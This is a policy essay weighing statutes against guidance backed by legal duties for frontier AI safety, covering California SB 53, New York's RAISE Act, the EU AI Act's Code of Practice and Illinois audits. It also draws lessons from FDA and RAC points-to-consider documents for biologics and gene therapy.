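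Supporters of binding rules reply that a statute can set the duty and let an agency update the test. The IND's requirement of "adequate information" already works roughly like this. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Wheeler wants a new agency partly for this reason. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues' podcast *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), he argues for more agile regulation and says existing agencies lack the culture, structure and staff for it. Cortez would let agencies experiment with timing rules, the simplest of which is an expiry date.

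Congress can also require a result and let developers choose the method. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That duty should outlast any particular test, though someone will still need a way to check that the switch works.

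The reply is good, but it moves some of the difficulty to the agency. If the updated test is binding, the agency will normally have to go through notice and comment for each update, and companies can sue over the result. If the test is only a recommendation, the enforceable part is a general duty, such as providing "adequate information", and a company may not know in advance what will satisfy it.

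A statute can also lock in weak rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Hashim adds that the bill would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later.

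## The case for guidance backed by legal duties

People who want guidance backed by law would have a legislature impose a general duty on developers, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low, and leave the tests and safeguards to documents that are easier to rewrite than a statute. A company may not know in advance what will satisfy such a duty, but supporters accept that uncertainty because the methods can change without amending the law. FDA already oversees gene therapy trials in roughly this way, and it can halt a trial with a clinical hold if necessary.

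In AI policy, this approach is often called "trust but verify", a name that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents it as a way to ease the choice between legislating too early and too late. California trusts developers to design their own precautions, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. This evidence can also help legislators decide what the next law should contain.

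### When a duty should be general

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use a contrast between two driving laws to work out how detailed the law on frontier AI should be. A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour is easy to obey and enforce. A duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" also covers fog and ice, but somebody has to judge what was reasonable. They treat the choice between specific rules and broad principles as a matter of degree, and make it separately for each requirement.

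A detailed rule makes sense only if people understand the risk well and know which behaviour would reduce it. Companies' need for legal certainty usually favours more detail. The more closely companies' interests match the public's, the more freedom the regulator can give them.

Then they ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. The job should go to whoever has the expertise and information, can update the requirement as often as needed, and shares the purpose of the law. The choice also depends on whether the body that delegates the job can supervise the one that takes it on. A regulator should hesitate to delegate to a standards committee that industry dominates, especially if it can't take the job back.

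Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons shows how this works. Schuett and colleagues think the law on model testing should stay general for now, because the science is young and the best methods change quickly. The hardest part is elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools or further training to draw out everything a model can do. A company could run the test a rule prescribed, elicit badly, and report that the model was harmless. So the law might require developers to use adequate methods, test for named kinds of capability, involve independent outsiders, and take the results into account when deciding whether to release the model. By contrast, rules on what a developer must report about its model could already be quite specific.

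If developers want to spend less on safety than the public would like, they have a reason to interpret vague duties in their own favour and to do only what detailed rules literally require. Schuett and colleagues admit they can't tell which problem is worse. They would combine general duties with close supervision, including powers to demand information and correct bad practice, and perhaps regulators who work permanently in the developers' offices. They assume a regulator will find it easier to judge a company's safety case than to write detailed rules.

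That seems right, but their proposal depends mostly on the supervision, so a legislature that adopts the general duty without the supervisor has not adopted what they recommended.

They expect the rules to become more detailed as good practice becomes established and regulators learn, though this isn't inevitable. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved toward general ones from the 1990s, after the detailed rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island.

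### A safety framework that the developer must follow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns a developer's own promises into legal duties. The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred million billion billion) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a frontier safety framework that covers ten topics:

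- how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- how it uses outside assessors, and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice
- how it secures unreleased models against theft, responds to safety incidents, and manages risks from its own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight
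- how its internal governance makes sure that all this happens, and when it will update the framework.

The state does not choose the thresholds or the tests. The company must review its framework at least once a year and can rewrite it at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. It can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains what kind of material it removed and why.

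A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so one skipped test might count as several violations if the company also misreported it.

Only the legislature can amend the definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them.

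SB 53 also provides a way to give guidance legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least as strict as the state's own requirements. A developer may then choose to follow the guidance instead, but breaks California law if it fails to meet it. The federal agency could keep its guidance non-binding everywhere else, and California would have to withdraw the designation if a later version became less strict than the state's requirements.

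New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies most of this. The framework duty is worded slightly differently in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the bill that rewrote the act. A developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas in California it must describe how it "approaches" them. More important, the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). That office may be able to make the duties more precise without new legislation.

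The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the old maximums as $10 million and $30 million.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU put the safety duties themselves in the AI Act. A company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, but for models released before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

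The act contains little detail on how to do the evaluating. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code in a process run by the Commission's AI Office. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the act, while companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and is still bound by all of the act's requirements.

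This is close to how FDA guidance works, since a sponsor can use another approach if it satisfies the law. But the Code gives a company less protection than an official European standard would. If a company follows such a standard, it gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities start by assuming that it has complied. For a signatory to the Code, the Commission must only take its commitments into account when it sets a fine. Standards bodies were still working on the AI standards when *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) described the system.

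Signatories have to do more than SB 53 requires. They must all examine the four risks named in the Code's safety chapter, including the risk that a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They write a framework, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and promise to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They must reassess the framework at least once a year. They also send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, and bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. The AI Office can organise a revision of the Code, which is far simpler than getting the European Parliament and the member states to amend the act.

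The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the act intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to the leading developers because their turnover exceeds 500 million euros.

Companies complain that the act's general wording leaves them guessing. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty is useful, because companies and regulators learn what an abstract duty should mean by debating real cases, and a detailed rule written too soon would end the debate. This is a fair point if the regulator takes part. The AI Office is part of the Commission and not legally independent, so political pressure on the Commission could reach the people who judge the models.

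Few other governments have tried anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the EU, but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

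### Audits by outsiders

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin only on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

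In Illinois, the framework has much the same contents as in the other two states, and the company again writes and updates it. The auditor checks whether the company has complied. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also regulates the auditor's access, how long the company keeps the records, and the publication of results. The publication requirement differs from the White House accord, whose auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Illinois sets separate fines for first and later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

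California is instead regulating auditors before it requires anyone to hire them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws. SB 813 lets the state accredit auditors whom developers may choose to hire. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, with standards of independence, starting in 2029. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend, by mid-November, how California might make independent verification mandatory.

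Illinois will require audits a year before California's register opens, so the first auditors may start work without settled professional standards. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall, familiar from financial accounting, is that the company pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

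### One skipped test under each scheme

Suppose it is spring 2028 and all of these laws are still in force. A developer with revenue of $30 billion a year has a new model well above the computing thresholds. The company promised in its framework to test, before any release, whether the model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The test would take six weeks, but a rival is about to launch, so the company skips it and releases the model worldwide.

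| Scheme | What binds the company | Who can change the method | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | The company, and possibly the new state office through rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risk | The company within the Code; the AI Office can organise a new Code | Up to 3 percent of turnover, here $900 million, and possibly an order to withdraw the model |
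| Illinois, SB 315 | Have a framework and an annual outside audit | The company | An auditor who should notice, and fines |
| US executive order and White House accord | Nothing | Officials and the companies | No legal penalty |

This company earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. California's fine would not change the decision of any firm that gained from launching early, including the invented Alpha, which made an extra $45 million by skipping its test. The lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent, because the attorney general would publicly accuse the company of breaking its promise about biological weapons. The largest European fine would cost the company about 11 days' revenue, and losing the European market could cost far more.

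In California the company could also change its promise, which would be easier. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a change to publish the new framework and its reasons. On a plain reading, the company could drop the test, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments at release, and a careful reader might notice that the summary didn't cover biology.

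A developer probably could not drop biological risk from its framework altogether, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A framework with no method for assessing that risk would arguably not comply, but one that promised "expert review of biological risk where appropriate" probably would. A signatory to the European Code has less discretion, because the Code names the risk and the act imposes the duty to evaluate.

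The Illinois auditor should notice that the test is missing if the company promised it in its framework, but perhaps not until many months after the release. By then the company may have fixed the problem, or it may be too late to fix it.

Under the purely voluntary federal scheme, the company could skip the test without breaking any promise the government can enforce. The executive order's optional review covers hacking but not biology.

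In practice, the European duty may also protect people elsewhere, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One argument is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full safety paperwork only for Europe. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by market. The second argument is stronger for a biological weapons test, because a company that has run the test for the AI Office also has the result for California. However, the company could still release the model in the United States first and test it later.

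### Soft law first, statute later

Some supporters of binding duties would let companies and officials try out a practice voluntarily before the legislature makes it compulsory. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu describes soft law as fragile and statute as durable, and asks whether Trump's executive order on frontier models is a first step toward something durable. Liu fears that the legislature will never act, leaving "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

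Frontier safety frameworks have already gone through this sequence at the state level. METR, which evaluates AI models, developed the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own. Schuett and colleagues then advised legislators to be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In its findings, the legislature explained that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

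This made the law easier to write, because legislators could see working examples, and probably easier to pass, because the largest companies were already doing much of what it required. The approach also has conservative support. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

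But a legislature that copies voluntary practice may copy only the parts that companies find comfortable. Schuett and colleagues list four usual components of these policies: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a commitment to test for them, a plan of safeguards, and a commitment to pause if the company can't put the safeguards in place. SB 53's ten topics include the first three in some form, but not the commitment to pause. California doesn't require companies to make that commitment, though a company that includes it in its framework must keep it or publicly withdraw it.

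The sequence also needs a trigger for the second step. In California, the statute came about two years after the first company policy. At the federal level, neither the executive order nor the accord specifies a date or event that would turn its terms into law.

### Frameworks that promise little

SB 53 exposes a company that makes specific promises to more legal risk than one that makes vague promises. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, but the attorney general has little basis for a case against a rival that promises "appropriate testing" and runs three. Over time, the companies' lawyers will probably advise them to promise less.

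Critics of the law think it was too weak from the start. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. Moses objects that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no current rule in California sets a standard a model must meet before release. Singer and colleagues are much more supportive of SB 53, but also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They think the state still has choices to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

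Supporters of the mixed approach have two replies. The first is that auditors can catch companies that break their promises. But if an auditor only compares a company's conduct with its own framework, the rival with three tests passes and the company with nine fails. Such audits could strengthen the incentive to be vague. Schuett and colleagues want independent parties to test the models as well as check the companies' claims. That would work better, because an outsider can test whether a model helps with biological weapons regardless of what the company promised.

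The other reply is that the law, or a regulator acting under it, can list what every framework must contain, such as a test for biological risk, a stated threshold and the action that follows if a model crosses it. New York's "in detail" wording moves slightly in this direction, and the European Code's four named risks go further. Setting minimum content brings back a little of the danger of fixing the wrong test in law. But a list of risks goes out of date more slowly than a list of tests, and Schuett and colleagues accept that the law can name types of capability even while the methods are unsettled.

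Minimum content requirements and audits answer most of the objection, but they don't stop a company from testing diligently against a threshold set so high that no model will ever cross it. Someone outside the company has to be able to decide that the threshold is wrong. The AI Office can do that under the AI Act. SB 53 gives no California agency that role, and whether New York's new office can take it on will depend on the rules the office makes.

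Whoever takes the job will need staff who understand the models at least well enough to argue with the people who built them. Such people are scarce, and the companies also want to hire them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

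## How points to consider documents shaped biologics and gene therapy

FDA had staff who knew enough to debate the science with product developers. At a RAC meeting in July 1990, Henry Miller of FDA described the agency's experts as working laboratory scientists and said its reviewers often met investigators long before they applied to run a trial, according to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990). FDA's points to consider documents set out much of what such reviewers would want to know. RAC wrote its own, similarly named document for gene therapy. It is easy to find out what these documents contained but much harder to show that they changed what developers did.

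### Advice to the first biotechnology companies

By the mid-1980s, companies could put a human gene into bacteria or animal cells and collect the protein the cells made. FDA's *Points to Consider in the Production and Testing of New Drugs* (1985) was a 13-page draft on how to test such products. FDA wrote in the introduction that its suggestions were "expected to change with time as new knowledge is acquired" and nobody should treat them as definitive or complete.

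The suggestions were specific. FDA wanted each manufacturer to keep a master cell bank, a frozen stock from which all later production starts, and to check the cells for viruses at the end of every production run. It advised against using penicillin in production because traces could cause allergic reactions. It also warned that some products cause fever in people even after passing the standard tests, and described an extra check in which a laboratory grows human blood cells with the product, injects the fluid into rabbits, and sees whether they develop a fever. FDA left the amount of animal testing to a discussion about each product.

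Some of the draft stated legal requirements rather than advice. For example, a company needed a new licence or approval for a recombinant product even if the molecule was identical to one already on sale. Readers had to work out which sentences were binding, and this remained a problem for years. In 1997 FDA still wrote in its antibody document that a company using certain antibiotics in production "must" demonstrate their removal. The regulation on guidance that FDA adopted in 2000 restricts the word "must" to duties that already exist in law.

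### Four versions of the antibody guidance

Monoclonal antibodies are identical copies of a single antibody, which companies usually grow in animal cells. FDA announced its first points to consider for injectable ones in January 1984. It issued a new version in June 1987, a draft revision in August 1994, and another version in February 1997. FDA's *Points to Consider in the Characterization of Cell Lines* (1993) lists the 1987 version and notes that a revision was under way.

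Kathryn Zoon, who ran FDA's centre for biologics, introduced the 1997 version with a letter to manufacturers. She wrote that the points were "not regulations nor are they guidelines" and that her staff intended to update them continuously. FDA added that they were not checklists.

One important change in 1997 was lighter testing for small pilot trials in people with serious or immediately life-threatening diseases and no effective alternative treatment. These trials might have 5 to 20 patients at a single centre. FDA still wanted the company to check three vials of the final product for bacteria and fungi, but the company could skip the usual tests for stray viruses if its purification process included two dependable steps that removed or killed viruses in different ways. This makes sense because a patient with months to live loses more from a delay than from a small remaining risk of infection.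 FDA did not let companies use the shorter list of tests after the pilot stage.

FDA also made it easier to show that purification works. Mouse cells can produce viruses of their own, so a company adds a known amount of virus to the unpurified material and measures how much each step removes. FDA listed reported reductions of 3 to 4 powers of ten for acid treatment, 5 for solvent and detergent, and 4 to 8 for a very fine filter.

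Suppose, with an invented starting figure, that the raw material for one dose contains 100 million virus particles:

- Acid treatment that removes 3 powers of ten leaves 100,000 particles.
- Solvent and detergent then remove 5 more, which leaves about one particle per dose.
- A filter that removes 4 more leaves about one particle in every 10,000 doses.

FDA wanted the process to be able to remove substantially more virus than the material contained, so this company would need the filter. The company can add together the reductions from each step only if the steps work in different ways, because a virus that survives one acid bath may well survive a second.

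From 1997 a company could run this study once, on a model antibody, and apply the results to similar antibodies purified the same way at the same site. A company with ten closely related antibodies might avoid nine sets of studies. It still had to measure the virus in at least three batches of each new product. FDA announced that the idea also applied to recombinant products and that it intended to update its other guidance to match.

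FDA also used revisions to drop tests. When it replaced its 1987 advice on cell lines in 1993, it stopped recommending routine chromosome examinations of cells that grow indefinitely, because the results were of little use. It stopped asking companies to test whether rodent cell lines cause tumours, since experience had shown that virtually all of them do, and it dropped a test for cancer-related genes after studies suggested that such genes may play a part in normal growth. These changes are the best support in the biologics record for the argument that guidance lets an agency drop a poor test without much trouble, although the tests had been in FDA's advice to companies for six years by then.

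### How much leftover DNA is too much

The history of the limit on leftover cell DNA shows more clearly how revision worked. Medicines made in living cells contain traces of those cells' DNA. Many production cells divide indefinitely, as cancer cells do, and regulators worried that their DNA might cause tumours in patients.

In the 1985 draft, FDA suggested a test that could detect as little as about 10 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA per dose. FDA set no maximum for the DNA in a dose, though this figure is easily mistaken for one. It wrote only that a general reduction in DNA would minimise what it called theoretical concerns.

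The maximum came from a World Health Organization (WHO) group, which concluded in 1986 that the risk was negligible or absent if a dose contained less than 100 picograms. FDA cited that conclusion in 1993 and told companies to test every batch, but it let them set their own release limits at a purity they could reach consistently.

A human or mouse cell contains roughly 6 picograms of DNA, so WHO's limit allowed the DNA of about 17 cells in each dose. The 1985 test could detect the DNA of as few as two cells.

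WHO's experts met again in October 1996 and raised the limit a hundredfold, to 10 nanograms (10,000 picograms, or the DNA of about 1,700 cells), because they now considered the DNA less dangerous. The *CPMP Position Statement on DNA and Host Cell Proteins (HCP) Impurities* (1997), from the European Union's medicines agency, EMEA, explained that DNA from these cells "poses much less of a risk than previously thought". European regulators would now treat it as a general impurity.

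FDA published its new antibody document four months after the WHO meeting and kept the old figure of 100 picograms. But it softened the figure with "whenever possible" and let a company skip testing every batch if it showed that its process removed DNA. By 2013 both WHO and FDA recommended 10 nanograms, according to Yang (2013) in *Establishing Acceptable Limits of Residual DNA*. They also recommended a maximum fragment length of 200 base pairs, the units of the DNA chain. Most genes are much longer, so a fragment that short is unlikely to carry a working one.

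| Date | Source | Smallest amount the test should detect | Most DNA per dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1985 | FDA, recombinant products | About 10 picograms | No figure |
| 1986 | WHO | – | 100 picograms |
| 1993 | FDA, cell lines | – | Cites WHO's 100 picograms; companies set their own limits |
| October 1996 | WHO | – | 10,000 picograms |
| February 1997 | FDA, antibodies | 10 picograms | 100 picograms, "whenever possible" |
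| By 2013 | WHO and FDA, as Yang reports | – | 10,000 picograms, in pieces of up to 200 base pairs |

A batch with 3,000 picograms per dose has thirty times FDA's 1997 figure but less than a third of the maximum FDA later recommended.

A regulation that FDA cited in 1993 sets a binding limit of one part per million on a different impurity, leftover animal serum. If FDA had put the DNA limit in the same regulation, it would have needed notice and comment to raise it. The old figure did less damage as guidance because a company with a good case could ask FDA to accept more DNA.

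Even so, the change in advice did not automatically release companies from the old test, which had begun as a precaution but was by then part of each product's binding marketing authorisation. EMEA thought companies could reasonably stop routine DNA testing for products already on the market, but only after a formal change to each authorisation, supported by data.

### Documents that FDA still lists

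In February 2026 FDA's page *Other Recommendations for Biologics Manufacturers* still listed the points to consider on recombinant products, cell lines and antibodies. FDA's copy of the 1985 text is marked "draft". The page has no dates beside the titles and no note about which passages later guidance has superseded. The antibody document still contains the 100-picogram figure that WHO abandoned in 1996.

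FDA produced four versions of the antibody document in 13 years and then left the fourth in place for 29. This isn't necessarily neglect, since international guidelines were already taking over some of the subject in 1997 and FDA has since written guidance on narrower topics. Much of the old advice, such as keeping a master cell bank, is probably still sound. But FDA did not keep up the continuous updating that Zoon promised. A company that wants FDA's current view has to know which newer documents to read alongside the old ones, or ask FDA. Any agency that wrote guidance for frontier AI would also risk letting it go out of date once the people who started the project had moved on, and advice about AI models would become outdated much sooner than advice about cell banks.

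### RAC's questions for gene therapy

RAC's document was different from the start. LeRoy Walters, who chaired the working group that wrote it, later co-wrote a history of the text (Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, 2021). *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that only seven of the group's 15 members were laboratory scientists or clinicians. The others were ethicists, lawyers and specialists in public policy. The group discussed a first draft in October 1984, published a revised draft in January 1985, received 15 comments on it, and had a final text that August.

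People were confused about the status of the "Points to Consider" document from the beginning. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *NIH rDNA Human Gene Therapy "Points to Consider" Draft Document* that the draft "would require" investigators to submit information on side effects and cost. In the same article, Walters called it advice. Both descriptions were partly right. The document became an appendix to the NIH Guidelines, so it bound institutions that took NIH money for such research, but NIH only encouraged everyone else to use it.

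RAC mostly asked questions and did not prescribe tests. The version in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1995) asked investigators, among other things:

- why the disease was a good candidate for gene therapy, and what other treatments existed
- what percentage of the target cells took up the new gene, and how stable it was once inside
- how much gene transfer the treatment needed in order to work, and how the investigators had arrived at that figure
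- what tests they had used to look for contaminating viruses, and how sensitive those tests were.

RAC also wanted enough information to judge whether the gene might reach a patient's reproductive cells or whether the virus might infect relatives and medical staff. Investigators had five pages for their main answers, and had to attach the full protocol, the consent form and a one-page summary for non-specialists. The same questions worked for trials in both cancer and inherited disease, whereas a list of required tests might not have.

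Steven Rosenberg, a surgeon at the National Cancer Institute, was among the first to go through the process. His team wanted to mark patients' immune cells with a bacterial gene so it could track them in the body. Rosenberg (2021) recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that whenever the team changed the protocol to satisfy one panel, the earlier panels had to review it again. RAC approved it by 16 votes to 5. The NIH director wanted unanimity, so the team supplied more data and RAC voted again, 13 to 0 with one abstention. A lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin then added several months. The team treated its first patient in May 1989, almost a year after its first presentation to a review board. Rosenberg calls the experience exhausting and painfully slow.

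In July 1990 RAC approved the first two protocols that used genes as treatment. One was for children with a severe immune deficiency caused by a missing enzyme. The investigators planned to take a child's white blood cells, add a working gene for the enzyme, and return them. Before the final vote, a RAC subcommittee obtained a stronger warning about cancer in the consent form and a rule that the trial would stop after two deaths caused by the therapy. It also asked for the full data from an experiment in Milan, in which treated human cells survived in mice and untreated cells did not. RAC considered the experiment's weaknesses, which were that the Milan team had used a different virus and cells from a patient too healthy to qualify for the American trial, and approved the protocol by 16 votes to 1.

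In the other protocol, Rosenberg proposed giving patients with advanced cancer immune cells with an added gene for a toxic protein that can shrink tumours. The cells would at first produce an estimated 0.07 micrograms of the protein per kilogram of body weight per day, less than a hundredth of the amount known to be toxic. RAC's members worried less about the dose than about the consent form. The trial was meant to find the highest dose that patients could tolerate, but Charles Epstein, a RAC member, said that someone without scientific training would read the form and expect a treatment for cancer. Members redrafted the form's opening with Rosenberg during a coffee break, and RAC then approved the protocol 17 to 0.

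### How RAC and FDA revised their gene therapy documents

RAC amended its questions when a meeting exposed a problem. Until July 1990, even a small change to an approved protocol could mean waiting for the next meeting of a committee that met every four months. At its meeting that month, RAC voted to let the chairs of the committee and its subcommittee approve minor changes that did not increase the risk to patients.

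Another amendment came after Scott McIvor, a RAC member, noticed that several protocols in late 1990 contained little animal or laboratory data. According to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1991), he proposed requiring investigators to provide results demonstrating safety, efficacy and feasibility, and to explain why their animal or cell models were "the most appropriate". Others feared that a strong-willed reviewer would use the phrase to impose a favourite model. RAC dropped the word "most" and passed the amendment 17 to 1.

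In 1990 and 1991, RAC members also returned to consent forms and discussed whether patients needed a separate one when gene transfer was added to another treatment. Pink Sheet's *Gene Therapy Informed Consent Revised Points-to-Consider Proposal* describes a later proposal to require a separate form in all such cases. A subsequent version of the Points to Consider, in NIH's *Appendix M*, includes conditions for considering gene transfer before birth, which RAC had not covered in 1985.

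One passage hardly changed. Over lunch on April 1, 1985, three members of the working group drafted a statement that RAC would not "at present" consider deliberate changes to genes that patients pass on to their children. Although the wording was provisional, it stayed in the document with minor edits for 34 years, until RAC's oversight role ended in 2019. RAC may have been right to leave it alone.

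FDA's own gene therapy document followed in 1991. Two years later FDA wrote in a notice that its approach might evolve with the science, and in February 1996 it published a draft addendum, as BioCentury's *FDA update on gene therapy* (1996) reported. FDA's *Guidance for Human Somatic Cell Therapy and Gene Therapy* (1998) fully replaced the 1991 document in March 1998. By then investigators were using more kinds of vectors and giving them directly to patients. The new guidance has separate sections on plasmids (small rings of DNA), retroviruses and adenoviruses.

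NIH and FDA tried to merge their paperwork in 1994, but a binding rule complicated the change in guidance. They first planned for investigators to send everything to FDA, which would pass a copy to NIH. FDA's lawyers objected that the agency might first have to amend its IND regulation, because the applications contained proprietary information. The agencies chose the simpler option of having investigators send the same package to both, so from 1995 RAC's questions were part of what gene therapy investigators submitted to FDA.

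### Did developers change what they did?

RAC's minutes show that investigators rewrote consent forms, added stopping rules and ran new experiments after reviewers questioned them. Fred Ledley of Baylor College of Medicine, for example, wanted to transplant genetically marked liver cells into children with liver failure. In April 1991 RAC's subcommittee doubted that the method was feasible. By the end of May his team had transplanted stained cells into a baboon and found that they made up about 5 percent of the liver cells it counted. The team also had results from human liver cells, which reached Ledley by courier during the meeting. McIvor, one of the main reviewers, was satisfied. The team had some luck, since the baboon was already due to be killed because of seizures and the human cells had only just become available, but the reviewers' doubts clearly influenced how the team used them.

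The written questions were less effective without a reviewer, because investigators and local boards learned what the questions meant by watching RAC apply them. RAC had been asking about animal and laboratory studies for five years when McIvor noticed that many protocols still arrived without them. French Anderson, one of the investigators, told RAC that local boards were unsure what to do with gene therapy protocols and needed to see how the national committee handled the first few.

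At the time, these investigators still needed RAC's approval as well as FDA's consent. Their behaviour is good evidence for expert review by a body that can refuse approval, but rather weak evidence for non-binding advice.

The effect of FDA's documents is even harder to isolate. In 1997 FDA suggested that manufacturers who wanted to use other procedures discuss them with the agency first, in case it later found the data unacceptable. A company that then followed the document may have agreed with the science, or it may have been protecting its licence application. Comparing the tests that companies ran before and after each revision would give the best evidence, but most of that information is in confidential applications. Yang, who worked for the drug company MedImmune, called the recommended DNA limits "regulatory specifications" and proposed a method for justifying different ones. This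 hints that, at least in that company's field, people treated FDA's figures as the default and expected to need a good argument for anything else.

FDA's power to refuse a licence probably gave companies a reason to satisfy the agency, and they could learn how from its guidance. FDA could refuse licences both before and after February 1997, so that power can't explain why a company would stop repeating virus studies for each similar antibody after that date, but the new guidance can.

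The clearest case of compliance without a licence at stake predates all of these documents. Walters and colleagues write that when NIH reviewed laboratory work with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, even private laboratories complied, with only a few exceptions. They also note that several leaders in Congress wanted a new regulatory agency for human genetics in the mid-1980s, and that RAC forestalled it by offering to review gene therapy in public.

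## Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

FDA can't penalise a company for departing from guidance, but drug companies seldom depart from it when they need FDA's approval. Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) gives the fullest explanation. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people across eight areas of regulation in 2016 and 2017, and 23 percent of them were experts on FDA. About a quarter of the interviewees were career officials at federal agencies, nearly half worked in industry, and most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions.

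Parrillo found his interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, then asking those they named for more. This is a good way to learn about unwritten habits, and a reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, thought it suited the subject. But it can't show how often companies follow guidance.

Critics had long accused agencies of using guidance to coerce companies without going through notice and comment. Parrillo found that the pressure was real but not universal, and that most of it came from the way Congress had designed each regulatory scheme rather than from bad faith. It has four main sources:

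- The company needs the agency's permission. The pressure grows if the permission is valuable, the criteria are vague, a failed application is expensive to repeat, or the agency can take its time.
- The company deals with the agency repeatedly, under rules so complicated that it will sometimes break one. It follows guidance to earn trust, in the hope that officials will be lenient about honest mistakes.
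- Some of its own employees want to follow guidance, especially compliance officers.
- The agency can punish the company for breaking the underlying law. How much this matters depends on the chance of getting caught, the cost of fighting the case, the chance of losing it, and the penalty.

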